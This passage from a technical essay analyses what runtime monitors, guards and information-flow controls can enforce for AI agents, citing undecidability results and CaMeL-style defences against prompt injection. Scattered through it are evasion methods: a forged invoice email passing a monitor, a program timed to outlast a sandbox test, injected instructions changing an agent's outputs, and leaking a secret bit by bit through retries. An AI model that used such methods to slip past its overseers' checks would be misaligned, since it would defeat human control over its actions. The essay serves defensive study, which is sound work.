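The other half shows that a gate can enforce only safety properties. Suppose a gate enforces a policy that is not a safety property. Then some forbidden trace has only good prefixes. The agent can propose the actions of that trace one by one. At each step, the actions so far also begin some permitted trace, and the gate can't distinguish the two traces. Transparency requires it to let the permitted trace through, so it allows every action and thus the whole forbidden trace.

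Replacing one call with another, or choosing at random, does not let a monitor enforce any additional policies. If a monitor refers doubtful calls to a person, the theorem applies only if that person always returns an action that keeps the prefix good.

Ray also considers whether a given set of rules could ever block anything, which is a simpler problem for people who write rules. An algorithm can determine this for a family of rules that includes spending caps and bans on sending after a user revokes access. No algorithm can determine it in every case if the rules may use two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero.

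The rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" is harder to enforce when payments are irreversible. It is not a safety property, because at any finite point an unconfirmed payment may still be confirmed later. An edit automaton could hold the payment and release it when the confirmation arrives, but a gate has to decide when the agent proposes the payment. If the gate allows the payment and no confirmation follows, the money is gone and the rule is broken. If it blocks the payment, it may have interfered with a run in which the confirmation was about to arrive.

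How much the company loses here depends on what counts as a confirmation. If it is a manager's approval, the company can require it before payment. "No payment without an earlier approval" is a safety property, which a gate can easily enforce. If the confirmation is the supplier's receipt, payment has to come first, because the supplier sends a receipt only after the money arrives. Even the edit automaton would hold the payment forever while waiting for the receipt.

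The company might instead require a receipt within three days of every payment. This is a safety property, because a trace in which a payment has gone three days without a receipt is a bad prefix. But the violation happens when the third day ends, and a gate cannot stop time from passing. Ray's theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes the gate can block every action in the trace.

### Actions the monitor can only observe

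In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues extended Schneider's theory to cover such cases. They divide actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and only-observable ones, which it can record but not prevent. The tick of a clock is only observable, and most monitors can also only observe an administrator's decision to change someone's permissions.

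Two of their examples show the difference this makes. In one, nobody may log in for three time units after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or stop time from passing, but it can enforce the policy by refusing logins until enough time has passed. In the other, the system must deliver within three time units of every request. If three units have passed without a delivery, the run is still compliant, because a delivery could come before the next tick. If none comes, that tick will violate the policy, and the monitor cannot enforce the policy because it cannot stop the tick.

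The general condition, a stronger form of safety, is that every forbidden trace has a prefix that ends in a controllable action and that no continuation can repair. The login policy satisfies this because a login always completes the violation. The delivery policy does not, because a tick, which the monitor cannot control, completes the violation, and until that tick the trace could still have complied. Basin and colleagues proved that a monitor can enforce a policy exactly when the policy meets this condition, permits the empty trace, and has good prefixes that a program can recognise.

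The theorem is relative to a "trace universe", the set of traces that could occur. In the two examples, it contains only traces in which time never stops. Designers can check the condition automatically if they write both the policy and the universe as finite-state automata, although the check can take a lot of computation. For automata with an unlimited stack, no algorithm can perform the check in every case.

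A monitor could guarantee timely delivery by refusing every request, because a refused request cannot miss its deadline. This would enforce a stricter policy than the one its owner wanted. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, analysed monitors that may drop permitted actions in this way but cannot suppress some actions. Such a monitor can enforce a policy exactly when it can enforce some stricter safety policy by stopping the run in time.

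Suppose the trace so far is *u* and the agent proposes action *a*. The monitor must block *a* if some finite sequence *v* of uncontrollable actions would make *uav* a bad prefix. In other words, it must block any action after which other parties could break the policy without further action by the agent.

### The email to the colleague

The company could try to extend its cap to all payments, whoever makes them. A monitor can control the assistant's payments and emails, but not the colleague's payments. In the third-invoice example, the colleague's payment takes the total from 950 to 1,650 euros. Until that payment, the colleague could still have ignored the email, and the run could have stayed within the cap. The company-wide cap therefore fails Basin and colleagues' condition, and no monitor of the assistant can enforce it without also blocking compliant runs.

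How many compliant runs the monitor has to block depends on what the colleague might do. If the colleague can pay any amount at any time, even a monitor that blocks every one of the assistant's actions cannot prevent a payment of 1,100 euros, because the colleague could make it before the assistant has done anything.

The company can't get any guarantee without assuming some limits on what the colleague might do. It could assume that the colleague pays only after receiving an email from the assistant, but nothing about which emails lead to which payments. Then the monitor must block every email to the colleague, including one about lunch, because any of them might precede a payment of 1,100 euros. It must also block email to anyone else who could make payments in the same way, and to anyone who might forward the message to such a person. In most companies that is nearly everyone, so the company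 must either forbid nearly all of the assistant's email or give up the guarantee.

One could object that this model of the colleague is far too pessimistic, since accountants do not pay invoices because of a note about lunch. The theory partly supports this objection, because a more detailed model of the recipient removes traces from the universe. The colleague then has fewer ways to break the cap, and the monitor has less to block. The table shows what the monitor must still block once the assistant has paid 950 euros.

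| Assumption about the colleague | What the monitor must block |
|---|---|
| May pay any amount at any time | Even blocking everything is not enough |
| Pays only after an email from the assistant, but may then pay any amount | Every email that could reach the colleague |
| Pays only invoices attached to the assistant's emails, each at most once | Emails with invoices totalling more than 50 euros |
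| Never takes the company's total above 1,000 euros | No emails |

The policy in the third row looks workable. The monitor would count each emailed invoice as money already spent. If the assistant forwarded an invoice for 40 euros, the counter would rise to 990, and the assistant could then pay only 10 euros more that day, even if the colleague never paid the 40. The monitor would allow the note about lunch but block the third invoice, which is for 700 euros.

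But the company may have set the assistant's cap so that a person would look at invoices like the third. If so, the company is relying on the colleague's judgement, which makes the colleague part of the trusted computing base. It relies on the colleague in much the same way in the last row, where the monitor blocks nothing because the colleague keeps the total down.

The guarantee also depends on the model being right. Basin et al. use the trace universe for a modest assumption, that time never stops. An assumption about what will lead a colleague to pay is much bolder, and if the colleague does something outside the model, the theorem no longer applies. A forger has a strong incentive to cause this. An email could have a genuine invoice for 40 euros attached and say in the text that last month's bill for 700 is still unpaid and that the supplier's bank details have changed. The monitor in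 the third row would count 40 euros and let the message through.

Better models of the recipient are more promising when it is a program. Khoury and Hallé extend their results to monitors that can rule out some runs in advance, for example because someone has analysed the monitored program's code. Engineers could analyse a recipient similarly. If a deployment program reads three settings and ignores everything else, they can list what each change to those settings could cause, and the monitor needs to block only the dangerous changes. The list would be much longer if one of the settings were the name of a script to run, because the effects would then depend on what the script does.

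## Why the meaning of code and messages cannot always be judged in advance

If a configuration setting names a script to run, predicting the setting's effect requires working out what the script does. The company could try to automate that work with a guard, a check applied to a text or program before anyone releases or runs it. Suppose the guard reads every script the assistant writes and must block exactly those that would delete customer records. Searching for the deletion command is not enough, because a script may contain the command but never execute it, or may assemble it from pieces while running. The guard has to determine from the text what the script will do, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program.

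### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever, for example because they never leave a loop. The halting problem is to determine, from the text of any program and its input, whether the program will finish. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently that no algorithm solves it.

The proof is short. Suppose an algorithm D did solve it, so that D(*p*, *x*) always gives the correct answer, "halts" or "runs forever", for program *p* on input *x*. Someone could then use D to write a program G, which takes the text of a program *p* as its input and does the following:

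1. Compute D(*p*, *p*), the prediction of what *p* does when its input is its own text.
2. If the answer is "halts", loop forever. If the answer is "runs forever", stop.

When G runs on its own text, it loops forever if D(G, G) is "halts" and stops if D(G, G) is "runs forever". D is wrong in both cases, so there is no such algorithm.

A problem is decidable if some algorithm always finishes with the correct answer, and undecidable if none does. An undecidable problem can still have many easy cases. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that an algorithm can answer the halting problem, which asks whether a program eventually stops, for some programs, although every attempt at a complete solution fails on infinitely many. Running a program until it stops confirms that it halts, but a program that is still running after a week may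 still stop later, so waiting can't confirm that it runs forever.

### From halting to harm

For any program T and input *x*, one can write a script that runs T on *x*, with no outside effects, and then deletes the customer records. The script reaches the deletion only if T finishes, so it is harmful exactly when T halts on *x*. If the guard judged every such script correctly, it would solve the halting problem, because its verdict on each script would show whether T halts on *x*. Computer scientists call this kind of translation from one problem to another a reduction.

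The deletion command is visible in all these scripts, but it is hard to determine whether a script ever reaches it. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example only a few lines long. The program checks the even numbers from 4 upward and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture holds that no such number exists. No one has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but no one has proved the conjecture, and certifying the program as safe would require proving it.

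Computer scientists have used such arguments about security since the 1980s. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, considered programs that infect other programs by inserting copies of themselves, and supposed that some procedure could recognise all of them from their text. Cohen then described a "contradictory virus", which runs the procedure on itself and infects other programs only if the procedure classifies it as not a virus, so either classification is wrong.

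*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies the reduction to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. The paper defines containment as a control strategy that predicts whether a program will harm people and disables it if and only if it will. Its test program runs an arbitrary computation and then an explicitly harmful routine, so predicting whether it will harm people is as hard as the halting problem. The paper concludes that containment is impossible.

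Their proof supports a narrower conclusion than their title suggests. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) points out that the proof covers only the general case of arbitrary programs, so it leaves open whether someone could judge a particular AI system. The proof also concerns prediction, so it does not apply to a control that stops a harmful action when it occurs.

### Rice's theorem

A guard might look for something other than deletions, such as payments or messages to outsiders. Rice's theorem, from 1953, covers all such cases. It states that any property of what programs do is undecidable if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether a script contains the word "delete", which an algorithm can easily check.

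Rice's original theorem is about the results programs return. This is awkward for security, because a program can delete records and never return anything. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) therefore restates the theorem for traces, so that two programs count as the same if they perform the same actions in the same order on every input.

The proof follows the same plan as the reduction above. Suppose the policy permits a program that never acts and forbids some other program *q*. For any program T and input *x*, we can build a new program that silently runs T on *x* and, if T finishes, behaves like *q*. If T never finishes, the new program never acts, so the policy permits it. If T finishes, it behaves like *q*, so the policy forbids it. An algorithm that could decide whether the policy permits such programs would therefore solve the halting problem.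 If the policy instead forbids the inactive program, the same argument works with "permitted" and "forbidden" swapped.

The theorem does not cover rules that mention speed. Under the rule "No script may delete records within its first thousand steps," a slow program can pass while a fast one that performs the same actions fails. This rule is decidable because the guard can run the script for a thousand steps and check whether it deletes any records.

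### When a perfect guard exists

*LLM Censorship* (2023) applied Rice's theorem to language models to show that no filter can reliably detect impermissible programs in a model's output. Amer and colleagues later worked out exactly when a perfect guard exists.

A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. According to one theorem, for a language model that could produce any finite text, an exact guard is possible if and only if the policy is decidable. If the policy is undecidable, any guard will be wrong about infinitely many outputs, and a sound guard will block infinitely many that the policy permits.

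If a policy is undecidable, any guard for it must make infinitely many errors. If the guard made only finitely many, somebody could list them in a table and add the table to the guard. The corrected guard would then decide the policy, which is impossible.

The theorem applies to any guard that is a computer program, including one built on a language model, however capable. Letting the guard make random choices doesn't help either. Amer and colleagues proved that for every such guard, there is some output on which it is wrong with probability at least one half. The theorem also assumes more about the model's range than is needed to rule out an exact guard. The model only has to be able to produce the scripts used in the reduction.

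Whether a perfect guard is possible depends partly on how the company writes the rule. A guard can perfectly enforce "no script may contain any phrase on this list", but no guard can perfectly enforce "no script may delete customer records". The company wants the second rule. The first blocks harmless scripts that mention a listed phrase and allows harmful scripts that avoid the list.

### What a monitor can do that a guard cannot

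A monitor stops actions as a program attempts them, so it may not have to judge the program's text. Amer and colleagues prove that, for safety properties, exact enforcement is possible if and only if an algorithm can decide which finite traces are forbidden. This agrees with earlier work on monitors.

If the policy forbids particular actions, the test is easy. Let *H* be the set of harmful actions, here only the deletion of customer records. A trace is in Bad if it contains an action from *H*, so the monitor checks each proposed action and stops the program if the action is in *H*. This prevents every deletion without stopping any script that would have complied.

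So no guard can always tell from a script's text whether it will delete the records, yet a monitor can block exactly the deletions. The monitor's task is easier because it only has to check each operation as the script attempts it. When it runs the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture, it does not have to determine whether a counterexample exists. It lets the search continue and intervenes only if the program tries to delete the records. However, the company does not learn in advance whether a script will attempt a deletion, so the script may do half its work before the monitor stops it.

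This result depends on complete mediation and a full list of the harmful actions. Amer and colleagues therefore prefer checking what an agent does over judging in advance what it writes when enforcement has to be exact.

### When the harmful act is a delivery

The company's assistant also writes scripts for others to run, perhaps on a machine that the monitor does not cover. To prevent the damage before the assistant delivers a script, the company needs a rule like "never deliver a script that would delete customer records".

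Amer and colleagues model this with a special action, written "!", which hands the text written so far to somebody who will read it or a machine that will run it. Let *B* be the set of texts that the agent must not deliver, and let Bad now contain every trace in which it has delivered one of them. For any text *w*:

*w*! is in Bad exactly when *w* is in *B*.

Their Proposition 1 follows, because an algorithm that decided Bad would also decide *B*. So if *B* is undecidable, no monitor can enforce the rule exactly.

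The mediation works here, since the monitor observes the delivery, has the script's full text, and can block the delivery. But to decide whether to block it, the monitor has to judge from the text what the script will do, which is the same problem the guard had. Amer and colleagues note that some harmful programs perform only ordinary operations, such as writing a file, and do harm through what they write.

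Cohen had found a similar difficulty in 1984 when considering whether to detect viruses by their behaviour. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus under Cohen's definition, though it is usually legitimate. Whether it does damage depends on its input, so a detector that watches the compiler also has to judge the input from its text.

The company can avoid the problem if it also monitors the machine that runs the script. The violation is then the deletion itself, which the monitor can observe and stop. The monitor can therefore be exact again, which is impossible when it has to judge the script in advance.

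### Recipients who follow instructions

An email can also lead to harm through what its recipient does. Amer and colleagues describe a recipient as a function that takes a message and returns the sequence of actions the recipient then performs. They call a recipient "instructable" if a computable procedure can translate any program into a message that makes the recipient perform exactly that program's actions.

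No algorithm can decide for every message whether it will lead an instructable recipient to take a harmful action. The proof translates the scripts from the reduction into messages. Each of these messages leads to harm exactly when its corresponding computation T halts, so a perfect guard for messages would solve the halting problem.

The premise describes an idealised interpreter of programs that never makes a mistake and has unlimited time and memory. People do not fit this description. Suppose the colleague in accounts receives an email with instructions to check every even number in turn and pay 700 euros on finding one that is not the sum of two primes. The colleague would ignore the message or ask the sender what it was about, rather than check numbers forever. Amer and colleagues therefore say that their result "is not a theorem about persuasion". They also do not think it applies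 to an AI agent merely because the agent reads documents and is vulnerable to prompt injection.

*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) instead argues that a chatbot that leads someone to commit a crime is, "in a very abstract way", passing the person a dangerous program as data, so checking its output is impossible for the same mathematical reasons. This argument holds only if people carry out messages as a computer carries out programs, and the paper gives no reason to think they do, so Amer and colleagues seem right to leave people out of the theorem.

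An email to a person is still hard to judge, but usually because information is missing, as with the third invoice, and not because of the halting problem.

### What evidence can confirm

A guard could approve only programs for which it has evidence of safety and keep the rest waiting, so it might not have to give a verdict on every program. Pérez-Acle examined what such evidence can establish, assuming a machine must be able to check it in finite time. A class of programs is "confirmable" if some procedure eventually accepts every member and never accepts anything else. The procedure may run forever on programs outside the class.

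The guard can confirm any violation of the rule "never delete the records" by running the program until it attempts a deletion. Anyone can then check the result by running the program for the same number of steps. But no procedure can confirm every compliant program. Through the reduction, such a procedure would also confirm every case in which T runs forever. Running it alongside T would then eventually show whether T halts, which would solve the halting problem.

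Confidentiality is worse, because neither violations nor compliance are confirmable. Pérez-Acle considers a program that holds a secret, either 0 or 1, and publishes a sequence of values. The program complies if it publishes the same sequence for both secrets. This is a form of noninterference in which the observer has no clock and cannot tell a program that has stopped from one that is still working silently. Two constructions prove the result:

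- A program first runs T and, if T finishes, publishes the secret. It complies exactly when T runs forever, so compliance is not confirmable.
- If the secret is 0, another program publishes 0 at once. If the secret is 1, it runs T first and publishes 0 only if T finishes. It violates the rule exactly when T runs forever, so violations are not confirmable either.

In the second program, the two published sequences differ while T is running, but the missing value might only be late. The rule that a program must eventually answer every request has the same problem. A request that has waited a long time may still get an answer, and a program that has answered every request so far may fail on the next one.

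| Rule | Are all violations confirmable? | Are all compliant programs confirmable? |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete the records | Yes | No |
| Publish the same values whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, for a fixed number of steps and requests | Yes | Yes |

More generally, Pérez-Acle shows that evidence can confirm a property of a program's visible behaviour only if a finite record of that behaviour is enough to establish it. This rules out properties that say "never" or "always eventually". A rule such as "the program publishes a signed statement before acting" can be confirmed, because once the program has done so, nothing it does later can change that. People who write rules for agents can sometimes choose this form, although the rule against deleting records seems hard to write that way.

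Given a certification method that never certifies unsafe programs, one can also write a safe program that the method fails to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A certificate would therefore make the program unsafe, so the method cannot certify it. The search never ends, and the program never does any harm. Such a program is only slightly longer than the one that checks the certificates. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple methods, adding fewer than 950 characters to each checker, and none of the methods certified the program built against it.

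### A time limit

Suppose the company requires only that a script delete no records in its first *T* steps. The rule is now decidable because the guard can run the script for *T* steps in a sandbox, where a deletion does no damage, and check whether it attempts one.

This is slow for long scripts, but Pérez-Acle proves that no guard can reach the right verdict much sooner for every program by reading its text. The proof uses a program that runs the guard on the program's own text. If the verdict is "permitted", the program deletes the records, and if the verdict is "forbidden", it does nothing. If the guard gives its verdict well before step *T*, the program has enough time to make the verdict wrong. A guard that is always right must therefore spend about *T* steps on this very short program, up to a constant factor, so in the worst case it is hardly faster than the sandbox.

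Pérez-Acle also tested the argument on eight guards, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, and wrote a separate adversarial program for each guard. One guard simulated its program for the entire limit and was right every time. The other seven misjudged theirs at every limit. They included a guard that simulated the program for half the limit, one that searched the text for the forbidden operation, and one that flipped a coin.

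A time limit also restricts the verdict to what the script did during the test. A script that deletes nothing in the first hour may still delete something in the second, or when somebody runs it on different data. The limit protects the company only if it also applies when the script runs outside the test.

### Real machines are finite

The proofs so far allow programs unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with *m* bits of memory can be in at most 2^*m* configurations. If a program that receives no new input has not misbehaved after 2^*m* steps, it has returned to an earlier configuration and will repeat itself forever. The guard can therefore decide whether any such program will misbehave by running it for up to 2^*m* steps.

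The objection is correct, but the number of configurations doubles with each added bit of state. With 40 bits there are about a trillion, which take about 18 minutes to go through at a billion steps a second. With 80 bits, only enough to store ten letters of text, it takes 38 million years. Pérez-Acle shows that no cleverer method avoids this in the worst case. A guard that is always right about programs with *m* bits of state needs on the order of 2^*m* steps for some of them, and roughly as much memory as the programs it judges.

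Franco and Gershenson reach a similar result for complete agents. They model an agent as a language model that repeatedly asks a computer to run programs and reads the output. If the model's context, the size of the values and each program's running time are limited, it is decidable whether the agent will ever request a program from a given list of dangerous ones. But the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no time limit. Computer scientists know of no fast method for such problems. The difficulty remains even if the guard can read the model's complete description.

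Amer and colleagues note that for any fixed maximum output length, only finitely many texts are forbidden, so a list of them is an exact guard. But no algorithm can produce the correct list for every maximum length. They add that this does not show that any particular system lacks a guard or that its guard would require a lot of computation. However, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) constructs models whose harmful outputs no reasonably fast filter can distinguish from harmless ones.

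With finite memory, it is therefore possible in principle to judge a program in advance, but the worst case requires more computation than anyone can perform. Programs that reach this worst case may be rare.

### Most programs are easy to judge

Pérez-Acle measured how often the difficulty arises in programs that nobody designed to cause it, using 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 8 steps missed none of the shortest unsafe programs but 30.2% of the longest. Running the programs for 16 steps reduced the figure for the longest to 2.9%, and 32 steps to 0.2%. A test of 64 steps missed two unsafe programs in the whole experiment, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

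For confidentiality, by contrast, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length, no matter how long the test ran. In the two longest tests that Pérez-Acle examined for the cause, all of the wrongly rejected programs published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one sequence was longer than the other wherever the test stopped.

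A theoretical result also supports the objection. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* proves that, for one standard type of Turing machine, a fast algorithm solves the halting problem for nearly all programs, and that the share it covers approaches 100% as the programs get larger. But according to *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (2007), this is because most random programs run off the end of the machine's tape and crash before repeating an internal state. They are easy to judge because they do almost nothing. An agent writes programs that are meant to work, so we can learn little about them from results about random programs.

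Amer and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error. For any probability distribution over outputs, there is a sound guard that hardly ever blocks a permitted one. It passes only a finite list of permitted outputs that are likely to occur. No single algorithm can draw up such a list in every case, because that would require judging the outputs on it. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) similarly concludes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and that defenders should look for methods that work well in practice.

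The objection fails when somebody chooses the program to defeat the guard. An attacker who knows that the guard tests programs for 128 steps can write one that waits for 129. Cohen observed in 1984 that some virus can evade any given detector, even though a detector can be built to find any particular virus. In the company's case, a successful prompt injection lets an attacker influence which scripts the assistant writes.

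Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the resulting loss. Let α be the share of uses that are attacks, σ the probability that an attack gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the minimum cost of a successful attack. The expected loss per use is at least ασλ, however rarely the guard errs in ordinary use. If one use in a thousand is an attack, half the attacks succeed, and each successful attack costs at least 700 euros, the company loses at least 35 cents per use on average. None of these numbers come from the theorems, so the company would have to measure how often its guard fails, including against people trying to make it fail.

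### Restricting the programs

The company could also restrict the assistant to scripts that finish within a number of steps the guard can calculate from their text. The guard could then run each script and observe what it does. Amer and colleagues confirm that this restriction makes the rule against harmful actions decidable for a given input.

Restricting the script to a language in which every program is certain to finish does not settle what it would do on every possible input. Rice's theorem does not hold for such languages, and Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, works out exactly which properties an algorithm can decide for programs in one of them. Yet *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (2016) shows that some simple questions about all inputs remain undecidable there, such as whether a program ever gives the same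 output for two different inputs. A guard can run a program on any one input, but it can never finish trying every input. The company would need to limit the inputs as well, or find a proof that covers all of them.

The restriction also has to limit what programs can compute. Amer and colleagues point out that a rule about format alone does not do this. A list of approved tools fails in a similar way if one of the tools is an interpreter, which runs whatever program it receives as input. For example, a company that lets its assistant run Python has approved any Python program. Franco and Gershenson describe an agent that requests only approved tools but still runs a dangerous program by passing it to the interpreter as data.

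Some people have doubted that restricting programs is practical. In the published version of the work on viruses, Cohen (1987) included systems that cannot run general programs among those that could be protected, but thought that only limits on sharing were of practical interest. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that restricted programs would be useless for a superintelligence that has to deal with epidemics or climate change, because its input is the state of the world.

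These doubts matter less for an office assistant. A deployment file with three numerical settings doesn't need a general programming language, and the company loses little by forbidding one there. Some designs avoid judging programs altogether. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) proposes checking the structured requests that programs make, and Pérez-Acle asks only for a checkable list that includes every program the guard must admit and none that it must refuse. Undecidability rules out only a method that works for every program, so engineers can still prove that a particular program is safe, as they have done for an operating-system kernel.

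The restriction hurts the company most where it relies on the assistant to write software. Its customers expect programs that handle inputs nobody has listed and run for as long as they are needed, and no guard can always be right about such programs.

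## Tracking where information flows

In information-flow control, a monitor tracks where a text's contents came from and who may see them, so it doesn't have to judge what the text means. For example, if the assistant has read the payroll file, the monitor can keep everything derived from that file inside the company without working out whether a particular sentence reveals a salary.

### Labels

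Dorothy Denning set out the standard model in 1976. Every piece of data has a label from a fixed set, and the labels have an order, written ⊑ and read as "may flow to". The simplest set for secrecy has two labels, with public ⊑ secret, so public data may go into a secret file but secret data must stay out of public files.

Any two labels *a* and *b* have a join, *a* ⊔ *b*, the lowest label that both may flow to. A value computed from several inputs gets the join of their labels, so a total that includes one secret figure is secret. An ordered set of labels is a lattice if every pair of labels has a join and a highest label that may flow to both.

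Agents also need integrity labels, because they read text that strangers wrote. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual ordering, trusted ⊑ untrusted, in which mixing trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data. Each item then has two labels. The payroll file is secret and trusted, while a stranger's web page is public and untrusted.

Before each tool call, the monitor compares the labels of the arguments with what the destination accepts. An email to a supplier accepts only public text, and the payment tool accepts only trusted account numbers. If the assistant puts a payroll figure, which is labeled secret, in an email to a supplier, the monitor blocks the email. The check ignores the wording, so an attacker cannot get around it by rephrasing.

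### Explicit and implicit flows

Copying a payroll figure into an email is an explicit flow. Information can also flow implicitly, through a decision that depends on a secret. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, give the example of a program that sends the message "rich!" only if a customer's balance exceeds some threshold. The message doesn't contain the balance, but its arrival reveals that the balance exceeds the threshold. A tracker can catch this by applying the condition's label to everything the program does inside the branch.

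It is harder to catch information that flows through a branch the program skips. Garby and colleagues use a version of an example that Fenton and Denning described in the 1970s:

```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email("rich!")
```

If the balance is high, `tmp` becomes false and the program skips the instruction that would change `rich`. So `rich` stays true, and it keeps its public label because the program never assigned to it under a secret condition. The program then sends the email. If the balance is low, `rich` becomes false and the program sends no email. The value of `rich` therefore reveals whether the balance is high, but a tracker that raises labels only in the branches a program executes still labels it public.

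A tracker could also examine the skipped branch, since the program's text is available. A language model has no comparable text that shows which parts of its input affected its answer, so the safe assumption is that the answer depends on everything the model has read.

### Why one run is not enough

Goguen and Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, states it for agents. Any two runs that differ only in their secrets must look the same to the observer:

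for all runs σ and σ′ with the same public inputs, view(σ) = view(σ′).

Suppose the company is secretly deciding whether to close a warehouse, and a supplier asks when to deliver. The table shows how two possible assistants would reply.

| | The warehouse stays open | The warehouse closes |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | "Deliver on Tuesday" | "Deliver on Tuesday" |
| Assistant B | "Deliver on Tuesday" | "Please wait for our call" |

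Assistant A satisfies noninterference and assistant B violates it, but the two produce identical traces if the warehouse stays open. Noninterference is therefore a property of the whole set of traces an assistant can produce, and no division of single traces into permitted and forbidden ones can express it. Schneider's monitors cannot enforce it because they observe only one run.

Computer scientists call such a policy a hyperproperty. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) notes that standard methods of checking a running program cannot handle hyperproperties, and offers algorithms that compare several runs. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) proposes that the monitor construct a comparison run itself. The company could rerun its assistant with the opposite decision about the warehouse, keeping the model's random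 choices the same, and compare the replies. If they differed, the assistant would be leaking information about the decision. Matching replies would rule out a leak only for that pair of secrets and that request, and no procedure can confirm confidentiality for every program.

Labels avoid the comparison by enforcing the stricter rule that no value with a secret label may reach the supplier. This is a safety property that a monitor can check in a single run. If the tracker misses no flows, the rule also guarantees noninterference. But if assistant A read the warehouse file before replying, its answer would have a secret label, and the monitor would block "Deliver on Tuesday" even though the answer reveals nothing secret.

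### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) applies labels to agents. Suppose a user asks the assistant to "send the report to the address in this document". An ordinary agent would read the document alongside the request, which exposes it to prompt injection. CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., *CaMeLoT*, 2026).

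The "privileged" model reads the request but never the document. It writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, which might look like this in simplified form:

```
document = read_file("contact.pdf")
address = ask_quarantined("Find the email address", document)
report = read_file("report.pdf")
send_email(address, report)
```

The interpreter then runs the plan:

1. It reads the document and labels the text with its source and the people who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, although they travel with data, whereas Hardy's capabilities grant access to an object.
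2. It gives the text to the "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return a value such as an email address. Hidden instructions can change which address comes back, but they cannot add a step to the plan.
3. It gives the address the document's label and fetches the report, which has a label of its own.
4. Before sending the email, it passes the arguments and their labels to a policy for that tool, written in Python, which allows or denies the call.

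If a thief has altered the document, the plan stays the same and the interpreter still reaches the last line, but with the thief's address. Only the policy can stop the email. It could require that the recipient be allowed to read the report, which works if the company keeps a list of permitted readers. The label on the address doesn't help, because the right address would also have come from the same document, as the user requested. *SPA* (2026) points out that CaMeL's guarantees therefore depend on someone writing correct and complete policies for each tool.

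### Results and exclusions

The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings, with attacks hidden in tool outputs. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gave an earlier figure of 67% and attributed many of the failures to treating all untrusted inputs as equally risky.

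The policies account for much of the drop in completed tasks. Garby and colleagues found that switching them on halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that, with policies on, its own system, ELBA, completed roughly twice as many Slack tasks as CaMeL. Both systems resisted all 105 attacks even with the policies off, apparently because separating the two models was enough to stop them. These attacks are therefore weak evidence for how much protection the policies add.

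Agents complete fewer tasks when they must plan before seeing any data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested teams of agents on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. Giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because a CaMeL agent can follow only the branches already in its plan, whereas an ordinary agent can add a step when a tool returns something unexpected.

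CaMeL also leaves some threats out of scope. Tallam and Miller note that it trusts the user's request and does not inspect the text it shows to the user, so a summary may repeat a hidden instruction that the user then follows. Secrets can also leak through error messages, timing and the number of times a loop runs. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter does not track the information revealed when a branch is skipped. They also found that the software around the interpreter retries after a refusal without tracking what each refusal reveals, so an attacker could extract a secret one bit at a time.

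### Successors to CaMeL

Several later systems build on CaMeL's use of a program as its plan. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before any tool runs. It translates the plan into a finite-state model and tests the model against rules such as "never disconnect a computer from the network without approval". If a path through the plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends that path to the planner, which can repair the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL's design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes one program with branches for what the agent may find, and the agent observes and verifies the screen before it acts.

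Garby and colleagues built a small programming language in which every value has a label, and proved a form of noninterference for every program in it, including programs that a model writes during a run. The machine-checked proof does not cover what an observer learns from whether a program finishes. On the banking tasks, their agent performed about as well as CaMeL without policies and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs.

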